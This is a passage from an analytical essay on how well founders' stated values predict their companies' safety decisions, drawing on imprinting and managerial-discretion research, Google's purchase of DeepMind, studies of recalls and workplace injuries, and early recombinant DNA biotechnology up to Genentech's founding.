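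Marquis, with Kunyuan Qiao, also studied entrepreneurs in China whose political background had exposed them to communist ideology. Their companies were less inclined to expand abroad, as one would expect of founders who had learned to distrust foreign capitalism. This is about as close as research on imprinting comes to studying a worldview, and it suggests that a belief formed early can still affect business decisions long after the founder's country has changed. But the researchers inferred the belief from the founders' histories, and a forecaster who has only a founder's speeches has less reliable evidence.

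Founders also bring habits from previous jobs. *Cultural Spawning* (Ahn and Greve, 2025) examines how the cultures of former employers reach new companies. The Stanford interviews contain signs of this. One founder who wanted employees to feel like family had learned this approach at Hewlett-Packard, where Bill Hewlett "still flipped hamburgers for us at the company picnic". The star model closely resembles academic science, and 80% of the medical and biotechnology founders in the 1996 study had it, compared with 17% of the others. Many of the medical and biotechnology founders had come from universities.

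Part of what sounds like a founder's personal philosophy may be ordinary practice in their profession. Forecasters can therefore learn from founders' work histories, and a résumé is harder to tailor to an audience than an interview. But Burton notes that founders may also avoid a former employer's model because they were unhappy under it. For example, OpenAI is a poor guide to what Anthropic's founders meant to build, even though they had worked there.

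### When an imprint changes its purpose

A founder's imprint can survive in a changed form, although most of this research treats it as something a company either keeps or loses. *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase* (De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips, 2020) is an ethnography, a study based on close observation from the inside, of a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. The staff kept the founders' imprint going, and new leaders and outside pressures then reworked it and added new elements. The original imprint was still there at the end, but it served a different function and took different forms.

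Something similar could easily happen to a safety practice. The founder of a medical-device company might insist on independent review of every product for fear of hurting patients. Ten years later, the company might still hold the reviews, but the sales staff now use them to win hospital contracts and the reviewers hardly ever stop anything. A visitor who saw the reviews might expect the company to make the decisions the founder would have made. To avoid that mistake, the visitor would need to ask when a review last delayed a product and what the delay cost.

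Because imprints can drift like this, the survival of a founder's language or procedures is weak evidence that they still do what the founder wanted. One venture is not enough to tell how often such drift happens.

### Employment is not safety

None of the 25 practices in the 1996 study concerned product safety. Fifteen of the companies worked in medicine or biotechnology, but the interviewers asked how the founders had meant to organize the company and its staff, not how they had meant to handle risks to patients. Fauchart and Gruber studied early strategy, and Marquis and Qiao studied expansion abroad. Researchers on imprinting have hardly studied whether founders' beliefs about danger last in the same way.

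Founders' ideas about safety may last less well than their ideas about workplace culture, because more outsiders care about safety decisions. A founder who wants the company to hold social events or hire for potential will meet little resistance. But the timing of a medical device's release matters to many people outside the company, including the regulator who has to approve it and the investors who are paying for the wait.

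## Whether the founder still decides

In the Stanford study, companies still run by a founder were much more likely than the others to have kept their original blueprint. Founders who stay in charge can defend their ideas, but only as far as other people let them. In 1987 the management scholars Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein called this freedom "managerial discretion". An executive has more of it when owners, directors, law and competitors leave more options open.

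Suppose one founder wants to delay a product six months and another wants to ship it today, but both have signed contracts with ruinous penalties for any delay beyond a week. Their products will come out within a week of each other, so knowing the founders' views improves a forecast by a few days at most. Without the contracts, their views could make a six-month difference. *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, by Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, quotes Hambrick and Finkelstein's general statement of this point: "if high discretion exists, executive orientations become reflected in organizational outcomes".

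*Managerial Discretion* (Wangrow, Schepker and Barker, 2015), a review of the research, lists three sources of executives' discretion. The first is the industry. Executives have more discretion where products differ widely and demand is growing, and less where regulation is heavy or a few large customers dominate. The second is the company, where spare cash widens an executive's options, while the company's age, its size and powerful colleagues narrow them. The third is the executive's own psychology, because some people see choices that others miss. For example, chief executives who believe that they control events tend to take greater risks and copy competitors less.

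The theory of discretion can reconcile the view that founders matter with the view that circumstances decide everything, since each can be true of different companies. But Wangrow and colleagues found that few studies had tested the theory's main claims, and that most had measured discretion by industry alone. Nobody has a reliable scale for how much weight a forecaster should give a particular founder's opinion.

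### How soon founders lose the top job

Many founders don't stay in charge for long. In an article reprinted by Harvard Business Review (2011), Noam Wasserman of Harvard Business School examined 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Half of the founders were no longer chief executive when their companies were three years old, and fewer than a quarter led their companies' initial public offerings. In a later talk, *When Founders are Replaced*, Wasserman (2012) said that half were replaced after a little more than four years. Boards initiated 73% of those changes.

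Success can hasten a founder's replacement as chief executive. Wasserman found that founders became more likely to be replaced after finishing the product and after each round of investment, and that 52% had been replaced by the third round. A company with a finished product needs someone who can sell and support it, and investors usually want seats on the board. A founder's early statements may therefore stop predicting the company's safety decisions just as it begins to sell something that could hurt people.

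Wasserman (2008), in *The founder's dilemma*, describes founders as choosing between being "rich" and being "king". Founders who give up more of the company to attract partners, staff and investors tend to build a more valuable business, but often lose control of it. In *The throne vs. the kingdom* (2015), a study of more than 6,000 private companies, Wasserman found lower valuations where founders still controlled the board, the chief executive's job or both. Each additional degree of control was associated with a valuation 17% to 22% lower. Some of that gap may exist because founders of unpromising companies keep control when no investor wants to take it from them.

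The choice between keeping control and raising money is hardest in industries that need a lot of money before they earn any. A founder who needs a laboratory or a large data center will probably have to give up control, though one who can build the product cheaply may never have to. Boards also choose which founders to keep. If investors remove founders whose caution costs too much, the remaining founders' statements will match their companies' safety decisions quite well, even though the investors make those decisions.

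Losing a founder may matter more to a company built on a cause. Haveman and Khaire (2004), in *Survival beyond succession?*, studied American magazines founded between 1741 and 1861, many of which promoted religious or political beliefs. They expected zealous founders to be especially hard to replace, and found that the effect of a founder's departure on a magazine's chances of failing depended strongly on its ideology. They also distinguished founders who edited a magazine from those who only published it, because editors chose the content and publishers handled the money. A founder who moves from running research to chairing the board may similarly keep the prestige but stop making the decisions that matter for safety.

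### Shares, charities and buyers

Founders who hold shares with extra votes can keep control of a company after selling most of it. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs only about 9.1% of the shares to outvote all the other shareholders. The founder can then replace directors who object to an expensive delay or a reckless launch.

When a charity controls a company, the charity's board has the final say over the business, and its directors must serve the charity's purpose. A founder's opinion counts only as far as the board shares it. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman, one of the company's co-founders.

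Public-benefit status gives a founder no extra votes. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, the directors of a public-benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This duty protects directors legally if they take a costly precaution, but does not require them to take it. Shareholders still elect the directors, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty.

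An acquisition usually transfers the final decision to the buyer. The founder keeps whatever powers the sale contract guarantees and can threaten to leave with valuable staff. Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind shows how much influence such guarantees can preserve. It involves two sets of founders, because Google's own founders had arranged to keep control of Google.

### What Google's founders promised

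When Google went public in August 2004, Larry Page and Sergey Brin promised prospective shareholders in the *Founders' IPO Letter* that the company would do good things for the world even if it had to forgo some short-term gains. They made this promise under the heading "Don't be evil". They also described a share structure that gave new investors one vote per share, while many existing shareholders, including the founders, had ten. They wrote that Google had a responsibility to the world and that this structure "helps ensure that this responsibility is met".

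The two founders did not hold a majority of the votes at first. Together with Eric Schmidt, the chief executive, they had 37.6%, while all the senior managers and directors combined had 61.4%. But the letter predicted that the founders' control would grow as shares changed hands, and Fortune (2014) concluded ten years later that Google was still their company "both on paper and in the real world". Google's *2011 Founders' Letter* had already set out a plan for non-voting shares, which would let the company issue more stock without weakening the founders' control.

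Google's record on weapons shows how little guidance the letter gave on particular decisions. Google agreed to help the US Defense Department analyze drone footage with AI under Project Maven. Employees protested, and in 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out building weapons. In February 2025 it removed that restriction. "Don't be evil" could justify any of these decisions, because someone who thinks a democracy's army needs good technology can call supplying it a duty. Founders who still have discretion are more likely to put their views into effect, but their decisions can't be predicted from a statement this vague.

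### What DeepMind's founders obtained

DeepMind's founders asked for something far more specific, an independent ethics board. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Google bought it in January 2014. Mark Zuckerberg had also been interested, but he balked when the founders insisted on the board, according to a passage from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* that Lovely reproduces. Their insistence was a costly signal because it put off a rich potential buyer.

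Google accepted conditions when it bought DeepMind. BBC's *Demis Hassabis*, an interview after the sale, reported that Google was setting up an ethics committee. *Newsnight 02/10/2014 10:30pm (live)*, a transcript of a television discussion in October 2014, records that Google had also agreed not to give DeepMind's software to the US military. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a wider ban in the sale contract, covering any military or weapons use.

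*DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article by Hodson based largely on anonymous sources, gives the most detailed account of the ethics board. It describes a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology if DeepMind ever created it. All three founders reportedly sat on the board, but DeepMind and Google never published its membership.

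On paper, this was unusually strong protection for a subsidiary. But it applied to a technology that did not yet exist, so it left most ordinary decisions to Google. DeepMind also depended on Google's money. According to Hodson, it lost £282 million in 2017, and most of the income he describes came from services to other companies in the Google group. The founders' informal power came from staff who were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google and could have left for a competitor.

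Accounts differ on whether the founders had to sell. Hodson reports that DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games. A LessWrong book review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, attributes the sale to uncomfortable limits on funding. The sale is a plain case of Wasserman's trade if the review is right, but if Hodson is right, the founders gave up ownership for faster progress toward AGI, and their own priorities led them to accept less control.

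### Did the founders lose control or change their minds?

What happened next could mean that the founders kept their views but lost the power to enforce them, or that they came to agree with what Google was doing. If they only lost power, their statements still show what they would do with more of it, but if they changed their minds, giving them more power would not bring back the old policy.

Google's takeover of DeepMind's health business is consistent with a founder losing control. In 2016 Suleyman, who led the business, wrote that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". In November 2018 Google moved the business into a new Google division, and Hodson found that DeepMind had given its partner hospitals only three days' notice. DeepMind replied that everyone had agreed to the move, and that no contract would transfer without the hospital's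 consent. Even if that is right, keeping Suleyman's promise now depended on Google, which he did not run. A member of the independent panel that reviewed the health business had already resigned in 2017 over concerns that the panel was window-dressing, although its chair disagreed.

The DeepMind founders' bid for autonomy is clearer evidence, because Google, the owner, denied them what they wanted. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of negotiations over a more independent legal structure for DeepMind. A change of heart by the founders doesn't explain that outcome.

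It is harder to say why the pace of work changed. In November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hassabis told Perrigo that he would advocate "*not* moving fast and breaking things". The following April, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, to "significantly accelerate" progress, as Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, reported. Competition is the likeliest cause, and it would have limited Hassabis's options whoever owned DeepMind. The merger also put Hassabis in charge of a much larger organization. A founder can gain authority within a company while the company as a whole has less room to slow down. (Faster work need not be careless, so the merger did not contradict the earlier remark outright.)

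Employee protests over Project Maven explain Google's 2018 weapons policy better than the views of DeepMind's founders do. The founders signed a public pledge that year not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons, and Google's new principles ruled out weapons too. Anyone who had predicted Google's policy from the founders' views would have been right, but Google's employees had more influence over the decision than the contract for DeepMind's sale seems to have had.

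The removal of the weapons clause in February 2025 looks more like a change of mind. In the announcement he co-wrote for Google, Hassabis cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. In April, Perrigo asked him whether abandoning the 2014 condition had been a compromise for the chance to build AGI. Hassabis said no and gave two reasons. The world had become much more dangerous, so nobody could assume that democratic values would win, and capable AI models were now freely available for anyone to use for any purpose. He called helping with cyber defense and biosecurity "a moral duty".

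The timing makes that explanation plausible, because the models Hassabis named, DeepSeek and Llama, came out after the 2018 pledge. A founder who had been overruled might have kept quiet or resigned rather than help write the announcement. But Hassabis also had good reason to defend his employer, whose computers he needed for his life's work. Google's practice had also changed before its policy did. TIME revealed the company's contract with Israel's defense ministry in 2024, and Perrigo reports that the services Google sells to militaries include DeepMind's AI. Hassabis may have changed his mind early and in private, or found reasons for something he could no longer stop. Outsiders can't tell which from his public statements, because a founder's agreement with the owner doesn't show whether the founder could have refused.

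Hassabis denied that his principles had changed. He said the rule had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, but that rule is general enough to support either the 2014 ban or its removal. The ban was more useful for forecasting, but it did not last. The 2018 pledge was narrower, and nothing Hassabis described in 2025 broke it, since cyber defense and biosecurity are not autonomous weapons. His belief about danger also barely changed. He still saw "significant risk" in AI and wanted international standards, so someone following only his warnings would not have noticed that the company's policy had reversed.

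The dates suggest that DeepMind's founders lost much of their independence between 2018 and 2021, and that Hassabis had accepted military work by 2025. Loss of control best explains Google's takeover of DeepMind's health work and the founders' failed bid for autonomy, while a change of mind at least helps to explain the end of the weapons clause. A forecaster in 2014 could have anticipated the loss of control by reading the terms of the sale, if they had been public, but to predict the change of mind would have had to guess how Hassabis would respond to a more dangerous world.

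### Why control doesn't make a company safer

Founders' statements predict a company's safety decisions better when the founders keep control, whether or not they worry about safety. Better prediction is therefore not in itself a reason for founders to keep control. Stockton Rush's opinion of certification predicted so much partly because he could fire a senior employee who challenged it. Larry Page reportedly dismisses efforts to prevent extinction by AI and, according to Lovely's sources, regards superintelligence as "just the next step in evolution". If those reports are accurate, they become more useful to a forecaster, and more worrying, the more power Page has over Google.

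Concentrated power also seems to make results more extreme. Adams and colleagues studied 336 large American companies from 1992 to 1999 and found that stock returns varied more where the chief executive had more power. The evidence was strongest for chief executives who had founded the company. They argue that a group has to compromise, so it rejects more ideas, both good and bad, while a powerful individual's mistakes go unchecked. They also tested alternative explanations, such as riskier businesses keeping their founders longer, and judged their results consistent with power causing the variation.

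Investors who own shares in many companies can accept that variation because gains on some offset losses on others, but another founder's excellent decision does nothing for people whom a dangerous product might injure. The worst decisions matter more for safety than the average one, and founder control appears to make both very good and very bad decisions more likely.

Founders may also be worse than other managers at the routine work that safety depends on. *Are Founder CEOs Good Managers?* (Bennett, Lawrence and Sadun, 2017) scored the management practices of more than 13,000 manufacturing firms in 32 countries from 1 to 5. Firms that a founder both owned and ran averaged 2.52, against 2.95 for the rest. The gap was wider for monitoring and setting targets than for managing people, which matters for safety because a plant that doesn't track its own processes will be slow to notice a hazard,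 even if its founder worries about hazards. Founder-run firms were smaller, younger and more common in poorer countries, which accounts for much of the gap, but a smaller one remained after adjusting for these and other characteristics. The survey did not measure safety, and the comparison cannot show that founders caused the low scores.

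## What large samples of companies show

Management researchers have studied hundreds of companies at a time to see whether executives' values are related to company decisions. Most of this research starts from upper echelons theory, which Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason proposed in 1984. According to the theory, executives face more information than they can absorb, so they interpret it through their own experience and values, and the company's choices partly reflect the people at the top. The theory should predict those choices best where executives have discretion over them.

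Chief executives rarely fill in questionnaires about their values, so some researchers infer those values from executives' actions and backgrounds, such as which politicians they gave money to or where they grew up. Others take official statements as the measure of values and check whether the company's conduct matches. Studies using the first method have found several links between inferred values and safety, while those using the second have mostly found conduct that doesn't match the statements.

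### Political donations and medical recalls

In 2013 M. K. Chin, Hambrick and Linda Treviño estimated how liberal or conservative chief executives were from their political donations. Companies with more liberal chief executives tended to do more for social responsibility, especially when those executives had more power. Donations have advantages over speeches as evidence because they cost money and are usually not meant to convince customers that a product is safe.

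Personality seems to affect how far executives achieve their goals. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a related study in which extraversion helped liberal chief executives reach social-responsibility goals and helped conservative ones cut staff proactively. Extraverted executives may therefore be easier to predict from their views than quieter ones.

Social responsibility is a broad category, though, and a company can give generously to charity while selling a dangerous product. *The Politics of Product Safety* (Wowak, Busenbark and colleagues, 2025) examined product recalls, which are much closer to a safety decision. It covered 88 companies that had 4,072 serious recalls of medical products between 2002 and 2015, and used federal donation records to measure the politics of each company's top managers. Companies whose top teams were one standard deviation more liberal than average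 issued 1.10 fewer recalls a year. (If the teams' politics follow a bell curve, about one in six is at least that liberal.) That is roughly a third of the average, which was about 3.3 serious recalls a year if all 88 companies were in the data throughout. But the more liberal teams took 22 days longer to start a recall.

A recall count alone doesn't show which companies were safer. A company may issue few recalls because its products are good or because it leaves bad ones on the market, and many recalls may result from careless manufacturing or from a conscientious manager who withdraws products as soon as a problem appears.

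To help tell whether liberal teams had better products or were just more reluctant to recall them, the researchers looked at adverse events. These are injuries and other problems that people report after using a product, whether or not the company recalls it. If liberal teams had only been avoiding recalls, their products should have had at least as many adverse events as other companies' products. They had fewer, and this accounted for part of the gap in recalls. Better products therefore probably explain some of the difference, though reluctance to recall could explain some of the rest. The researchers added this analysis after their main results, so it deserves a little less weight than a test planned in advance.

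Liberal teams, as judged by their donations, had fewer recalls than conservative teams, but their recalls were slower. A forecaster who assumed from the donations that liberal executives put patients first and conservative ones put money first would therefore have been right about the number of recalls but wrong about their speed. Politically mixed teams had about as few recalls as liberal teams and about as little delay as conservative ones. This suggests that disagreement among the top managers matters too, which makes it harder to forecast safety from one founder's opinions.

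### Who announces a recall, and when

Executives also have personal reasons to announce or delay a recall. Kevin Mayo, George Ball and Alex Mills studied 307 new chief executives and 584 voluntary recalls at 125 public consumer product companies from 1992 to 2016. According to *Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls* (2021), a summary of their work, recalls were 77% higher in about the first three years of a chief executive's tenure than later. The researchers think new chief executives can blame their predecessors for the defects. The pattern was stronger when the predecessor had left under poor circumstances, which made the blame easier to pass on.

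A founder who has run the company from the start has no predecessor to blame. The researchers give the example of Peloton, the exercise-equipment company, which hesitated to recall hazardous treadmills while its co-founder John Foley was chief executive. Peloton is only an illustration, but by the same reasoning founders in general have a motive to delay a recall, whatever they believe about safety. The motive probably grows stronger the more closely the public identifies them with the product.

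Regulators can limit this kind of delay. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical products, requires companies announcing a recall to report when they became aware of the defect. Mills puts the average time between awareness and recall for these products at about 90 days, so the extra 22 days that liberal teams took is a substantial delay.

Pay also matters because stock options reward executives for taking chances. An option gains value when the share price rises but costs its holder nothing when the price falls. Adam Wowak's *CEO stock option pay may increase product safety problems* (2015) describes a study he conducted with Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of 386 chief executives at public companies regulated by the FDA. Companies were more likely to have a recall if options had made up a larger share of the chief executive's pay over the previous two years. The researchers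 argue that options encourage executives to favor aggressiveness over thoroughness, which leads to mistakes in design and production.

Founder chief executives were "more or less immune" to this effect of stock options on recalls. Wowak suggests that founders may care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. If so, financial incentives are less likely to override their beliefs when they make safety decisions. But many founders already own so much stock that a few more options hardly change what they gain from a higher share price, which would also explain the result. Nor does this mean that founders' companies had fewer recalls.

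The study of pay treats a recall as a sign of earlier carelessness, while the study of tenure treats it at least partly as a sign of candor. Both explanations could apply to new chief executives, since stock options affected them most strongly and they were also quicker to admit to defects. To decide which explanation fits a particular recall by a new chief executive, one would have to find out when the defect arose and who knew about it.

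### Childhood disasters and workplace injuries

Injury figures are easier to interpret than recalls because fewer injuries are better, provided companies report them honestly. Michel Magnan, Yetaotao Qiu and Yu Wang used them to study more than 500 chief executives of large American companies between 2002 and 2011. They identified the counties where each executive had lived between the ages of 5 and 15 and matched these to records of natural disasters, according to Concordia University's *CEOs who have lived through natural disasters tend to prioritize safer workplaces*. They then compared the 10% of executives exposed to the most economic damage from disasters with the rest. Companies run by the first group reported about 24% fewer injuries, after the researchers adjusted for company and executive characteristics.

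Chief executives don't choose where they grow up, so this measure avoids the main problem with public statements, which can be tailored to impress investors. In an article for Claims Journal, the researchers suggest that living through a disaster may foster empathy and a sense of responsibility toward others. They also found that these companies were more likely to invest in health and safety programs and to ease excessive workloads, which are plausible ways for a chief executive's values to affect workplace safety.

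The link was strongest where chief executives had more power relative to their boards. Magnan interprets this to mean that powerful chief executives who believe in safety go ahead even when directors argue that it costs too much, while weaker ones back down. The link was also stronger in companies under intense pressure to meet earnings targets, and in industries with weaker unions. The earnings result suggests that some executives kept protecting workers under financial pressure that leads others to cut back on safety.

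But the researchers inferred the empathy rather than measuring it, and other research shows how uncertain such inferences are. Bernile, Rau and a co-author found in *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving* that chief executives who had lived through deadly disasters without extremely bad consequences ran more aggressive companies, while those who had seen the worst effects of disasters were more conservative. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Magnan and his colleagues looked at the most damaging disasters and report that caution about risk doesn't explain their result. Still, someone who knew only that a founder had lived through a hurricane as a child could not tell which way to adjust a forecast.

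The kind of power a chief executive holds also seems to matter for workplace safety. *Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?* (2021) used 31,924 yearly records from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011. Employees had fewer injuries and illnesses where the chief executive had structural power, broadly meaning authority from formal position, and more where the chief executive's power came from owning shares. Companies with founders as chief executives also had worse safety records.

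Fredrik Huhtamäki reached a similar conclusion about powerful chief executives in his 2021 doctoral thesis at the Hanken School of Economics in Finland. He called Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos "non-representative" of such executives because both have faced criticism over workplace safety. That may be true of powerful chief executives in general, but Musk and Bezos may be less unusual among those whose power comes from founding or owning the company.

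### Official values and daily practice

Sociologists call a gap between what an organization formally professes and what it does *decoupling*. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations adopt policies because outsiders expect them, then keep those policies separate from daily work to avoid disrupting it. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell later described a second form, in which an organization carries out a policy faithfully but the policy does little to achieve its stated goal.

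OceanGate's unenforced three-strikes rule is an example of the first form. The second would be a company requiring all employees to attend safety training that teaches them nothing. Neither form requires anyone to lie. A chief executive may sincerely approve a safety policy and never learn that the plant managers ignore it.

*The value of corporate culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) found that the values companies proclaim "appear irrelevant" to their performance. Among companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, 85% had a section on corporate values on their websites. Innovation appeared on 80% of the sites, and integrity and respect on 70%. Outsiders may learn little from such values because any company can easily claim them.

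The first draft of the study, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), compares the values companies advertised on their websites with employee surveys from the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks American employers. For safety, the economists used employees' responses to the statement "This is a physically safe place to work". Across the values they examined, they found no correlation between what companies advertised and what employees perceived. Managers' answers didn't correlate with the advertised values either, so the mismatch was not simply a failure by managers to pass the values on to staff.

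The correlations were, if anything, negative, but too weak to distinguish from zero. The economists suggested that some companies advertise a value to cover up a bad record, and gave as an example the oil company BP, which advertised safety.

Employees who liked their company tended to rate everything about it highly, which weakens the comparison. Their answers were so closely correlated that the economists treated them as a single score for part of their analysis. A survey like that can't easily distinguish an unusually safe company from one that is just pleasant to work for, so it might miss a real connection between advertising safety and providing it.

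Employees' opinions of their managers were more informative. According to Chicago Booth, the survey asked employees whether "Management's actions match its words" and whether management was honest and ethical. In a 2013 version of the paper, Guiso and colleagues reported that companies with higher scores on these questions were more productive and more profitable, but the differences were modest. A company one standard deviation higher on integrity was 0.09 standard deviations higher on profitability. Public companies scored lower on integrity than similar private ones, although venture-backed companies' scores did not seem to fall when they went public.

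None of this research measures safety decisions, but it suggests that a forecaster can learn more about whether a founder's words matter inside a company by asking its employees than by reading its website.

### The Business Roundtable statement

Since 1997 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, had held that corporations exist principally to serve shareholders. In August 2019 it published a statement in which 181 chief executives committed to delivering value to all their stakeholders, including employees and communities. Fortune (2021) reported that Luigi Zingales, an economist who had studied corporate values, called the statement "a marketing ploy with no real bite".

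Some companies signed the statement and many similar ones did not, which makes it a convenient test. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compares 141 public companies that were original signers with a large group of other companies, weighted to resemble the signers in size, finances and other characteristics. It counts penalties for breaking federal law in 2018, the year before the statement, and in 2020, the year after.

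Signers were 21.2 percentage points more likely than their peers to have a violation in a given year. About 54% of yearly records in the weighted sample included a violation, so the gap implies rates of roughly 65% for signers and 44% for their peers. Signers were also 14.3 points more likely to have broken labor laws, which include workplace-safety rules, and 10.8 points more likely to have broken environmental laws. Their records did not improve relative to their peers' after signing.

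The penalties are an imperfect measure of harm. Regulators catch only some violations, and the typical fine for a workplace-safety violation is under $10,000, so many cases may have been minor. The researchers left out product-safety violations because there were too few to analyze. The pandemic disrupted business in 2020, though the results were similar when the researchers added data from 2017 and 2021.

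An opposing study, *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024), found that signing was informative about a company. The argument is that an executive who signs and then mistreats employees risks public shaming and a reputation for dishonesty. Executives who don't share the statement's values are more likely to face these consequences, so they should sign less often. Dammann and Lawrence accept that this makes a signature only a "fuzzy" signal.

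Dammann and Lawrence found that signers had better scores for their treatment of employees, communities and the environment. Signing also predicted later improvement in the scores for employees and communities. The scores came from Refinitiv, a commercial firm that rates companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters.

The two studies reach opposing conclusions, but both found that signers had higher ESG scores. Raghunandan and Rajgopal, who used scores from Refinitiv and another rating firm, argue that these mostly reflect how much a company voluntarily discloses about itself. They cite their own earlier work, which found no correlation between the scores and legal compliance or carbon emissions. If they are right, the opposing study largely shows that companies willing to sign a public statement also publish more about their good works. For safety, penalties are better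 evidence despite their flaws, because regulators impose them and a company can't avoid them by disclosing more.

Dammann and Lawrence have one result that doesn't depend on ratings. Signers were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Leaving Russia could be expensive, so this is some evidence that signing reflected real values. But the public was watching which companies left, whereas few people notice when a company is fined for a missing guardrail.

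This difference shows a problem with the argument about costly signals. Shaming works only if people can tell that a company has broken its word, and a commitment to deliver value to everybody is too vague for that. In an interview with Columbia Business School, Rajgopal asked why anyone should bother with commitments if no one can be held accountable for them. The signers may not have expected much to change. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite research by Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, who found that almost none of the chief executives had asked their boards for approval before signing.

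### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

The studies suggest that forecasters should trust an executive's history and habits more than a company's list of values. This is a reasonable rough guide, but nobody has tested the two kinds of evidence against each other on the same companies and decisions. One set of studies covers medical recalls and executives' childhood experiences of disasters, while another covers legal penalties and the values listed on company websites.

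Donations are also a crude measure of what someone believes. A chief executive may give to a party because it favors lower taxes or because the local senator sits on a useful committee. Even a sincere donation is weak evidence of how dangerous the donor thinks a particular technology is. Donations may not reflect fixed personal values either. Hudson (2025), in *Selection or Socialization*, studied political change in top management teams at 823 American companies, looking at both the choice of new executives and changes in individuals' political activity. If executives adjust their giving to fit in with colleagues, their donations partly reflect the politics of the company they work for.

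Cause and effect are hard to separate in these studies because boards choose chief executives and executives choose where to work. Liberal managers might prefer companies that already make safer medical products, and a company that takes care of its workers might hire a chief executive known for doing the same. Studies of executives who lived through disasters as children are less open to this objection because the disasters happened long before anyone was hired. But researchers can test many features of an executive's life, and journal editors prefer to publish the links that researchers find over the absence of one, so some published links are probably due to chance.

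Few of the people in these studies are founders. The Roundtable's members mostly run large, established companies, and the Great Place to Work survey covered only employers with at least 1,000 employees and seven years in business, so a founder with 40 employees and a risky first product would appear in neither. A founder's own essay can also be specific and unpopular, while the values on a company's website are usually so agreeable that no competitor would reject them. The finding that advertised values didn't predict anything is therefore weak evidence against taking a founder's detailed argument seriously.

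Some kinds of talk do predict conduct, even in large companies. Raghunandan and Rajgopal describe a study by Chava, Du and Malakar, which found that companies that talked more about the environment on earnings calls with financial analysts later released less toxic pollution. Raghunandan and Rajgopal think this result may differ from theirs because executives on a call are often answering an analyst's question and have less chance to choose a flattering subject. By the same reasoning, a founder's answers to a well-informed interviewer are probably better evidence than an essay the founder chose to write.

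## Early biotechnology companies and the effect of outside rules

Most companies in large-sample studies are established and work under settled rules, which biotechnology lacked in the 1970s. Scientists warned publicly that their own technique might be dangerous, and one of them then helped start a company to sell products made with it. The rules that followed applied to university laboratories but not to companies. The episode is therefore a good test of whether a founder's beliefs or outside pressure better explains what a company does.

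### From a moratorium to guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms. They put the combined molecule, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium, usually *E. coli*, which copied the DNA as it multiplied. *E. coli* lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so a gene that escaped from a laboratory might spread.

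In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, to consider having guidelines drawn up. They conceded that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that their request would delay or even end some worthwhile research.

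Several signers were doing this kind of research themselves, and the letter's notes cite Herbert Boyer's unpublished results. These signers had something to lose by signing, which makes the letter stronger evidence that they meant what it said. Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

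In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under precautions. Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by 1976 the agreement was losing influence over scientists, while opponents in several communities threatened to get the research regulated or banned locally. He issued NIH's guidelines that June. They prohibited some experiments and set containment levels for others, which specified how secure the laboratory and how weak the bacteria had to be. A laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH money, but companies that took no NIH money could legally ignore them.

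### What Genentech's founders had said

Boyer, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), founded Genentech in 1976 with Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist. They planned to make drugs in altered bacteria.

The 1974 letter is more useful for forecasting than most founders' statements because it named particular experiments. But it concerned laboratory research rather than factories, and it asked for a delay only until researchers had tried to assess the hazards, so Boyer did not contradict it by starting a company.

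His signature on the letter may not show how worried he was, either. It probably suggests more alarm than he remembers feeling. In the DNA Learning Center's undated interview *Feelings at Asilomar meeting, Herbert Boyer*, he recalls the meeting as "a very dire experience" during which he hardly slept. He says the participants knew little about infectious diseases and seemed to be regulating themselves to keep the government out, which struck him as "self-serving". Boyer said this long afterward, when most of the fear had passed, so he may have been reading later doubts back into 1975.

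Swanson's views on risk are harder to establish. In the interview *Thomas Kiley*, Genentech's early lawyer says that Swanson's only objective at first was to make and sell human insulin (Kiley, 2013). Swanson was disappointed when the scientists insisted on starting with somatostatin, a simpler hormone that had no market. He was evidently in a hurry to have a product, but that doesn't show how dangerous he thought the work was.

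### How Genentech treated the guidelines

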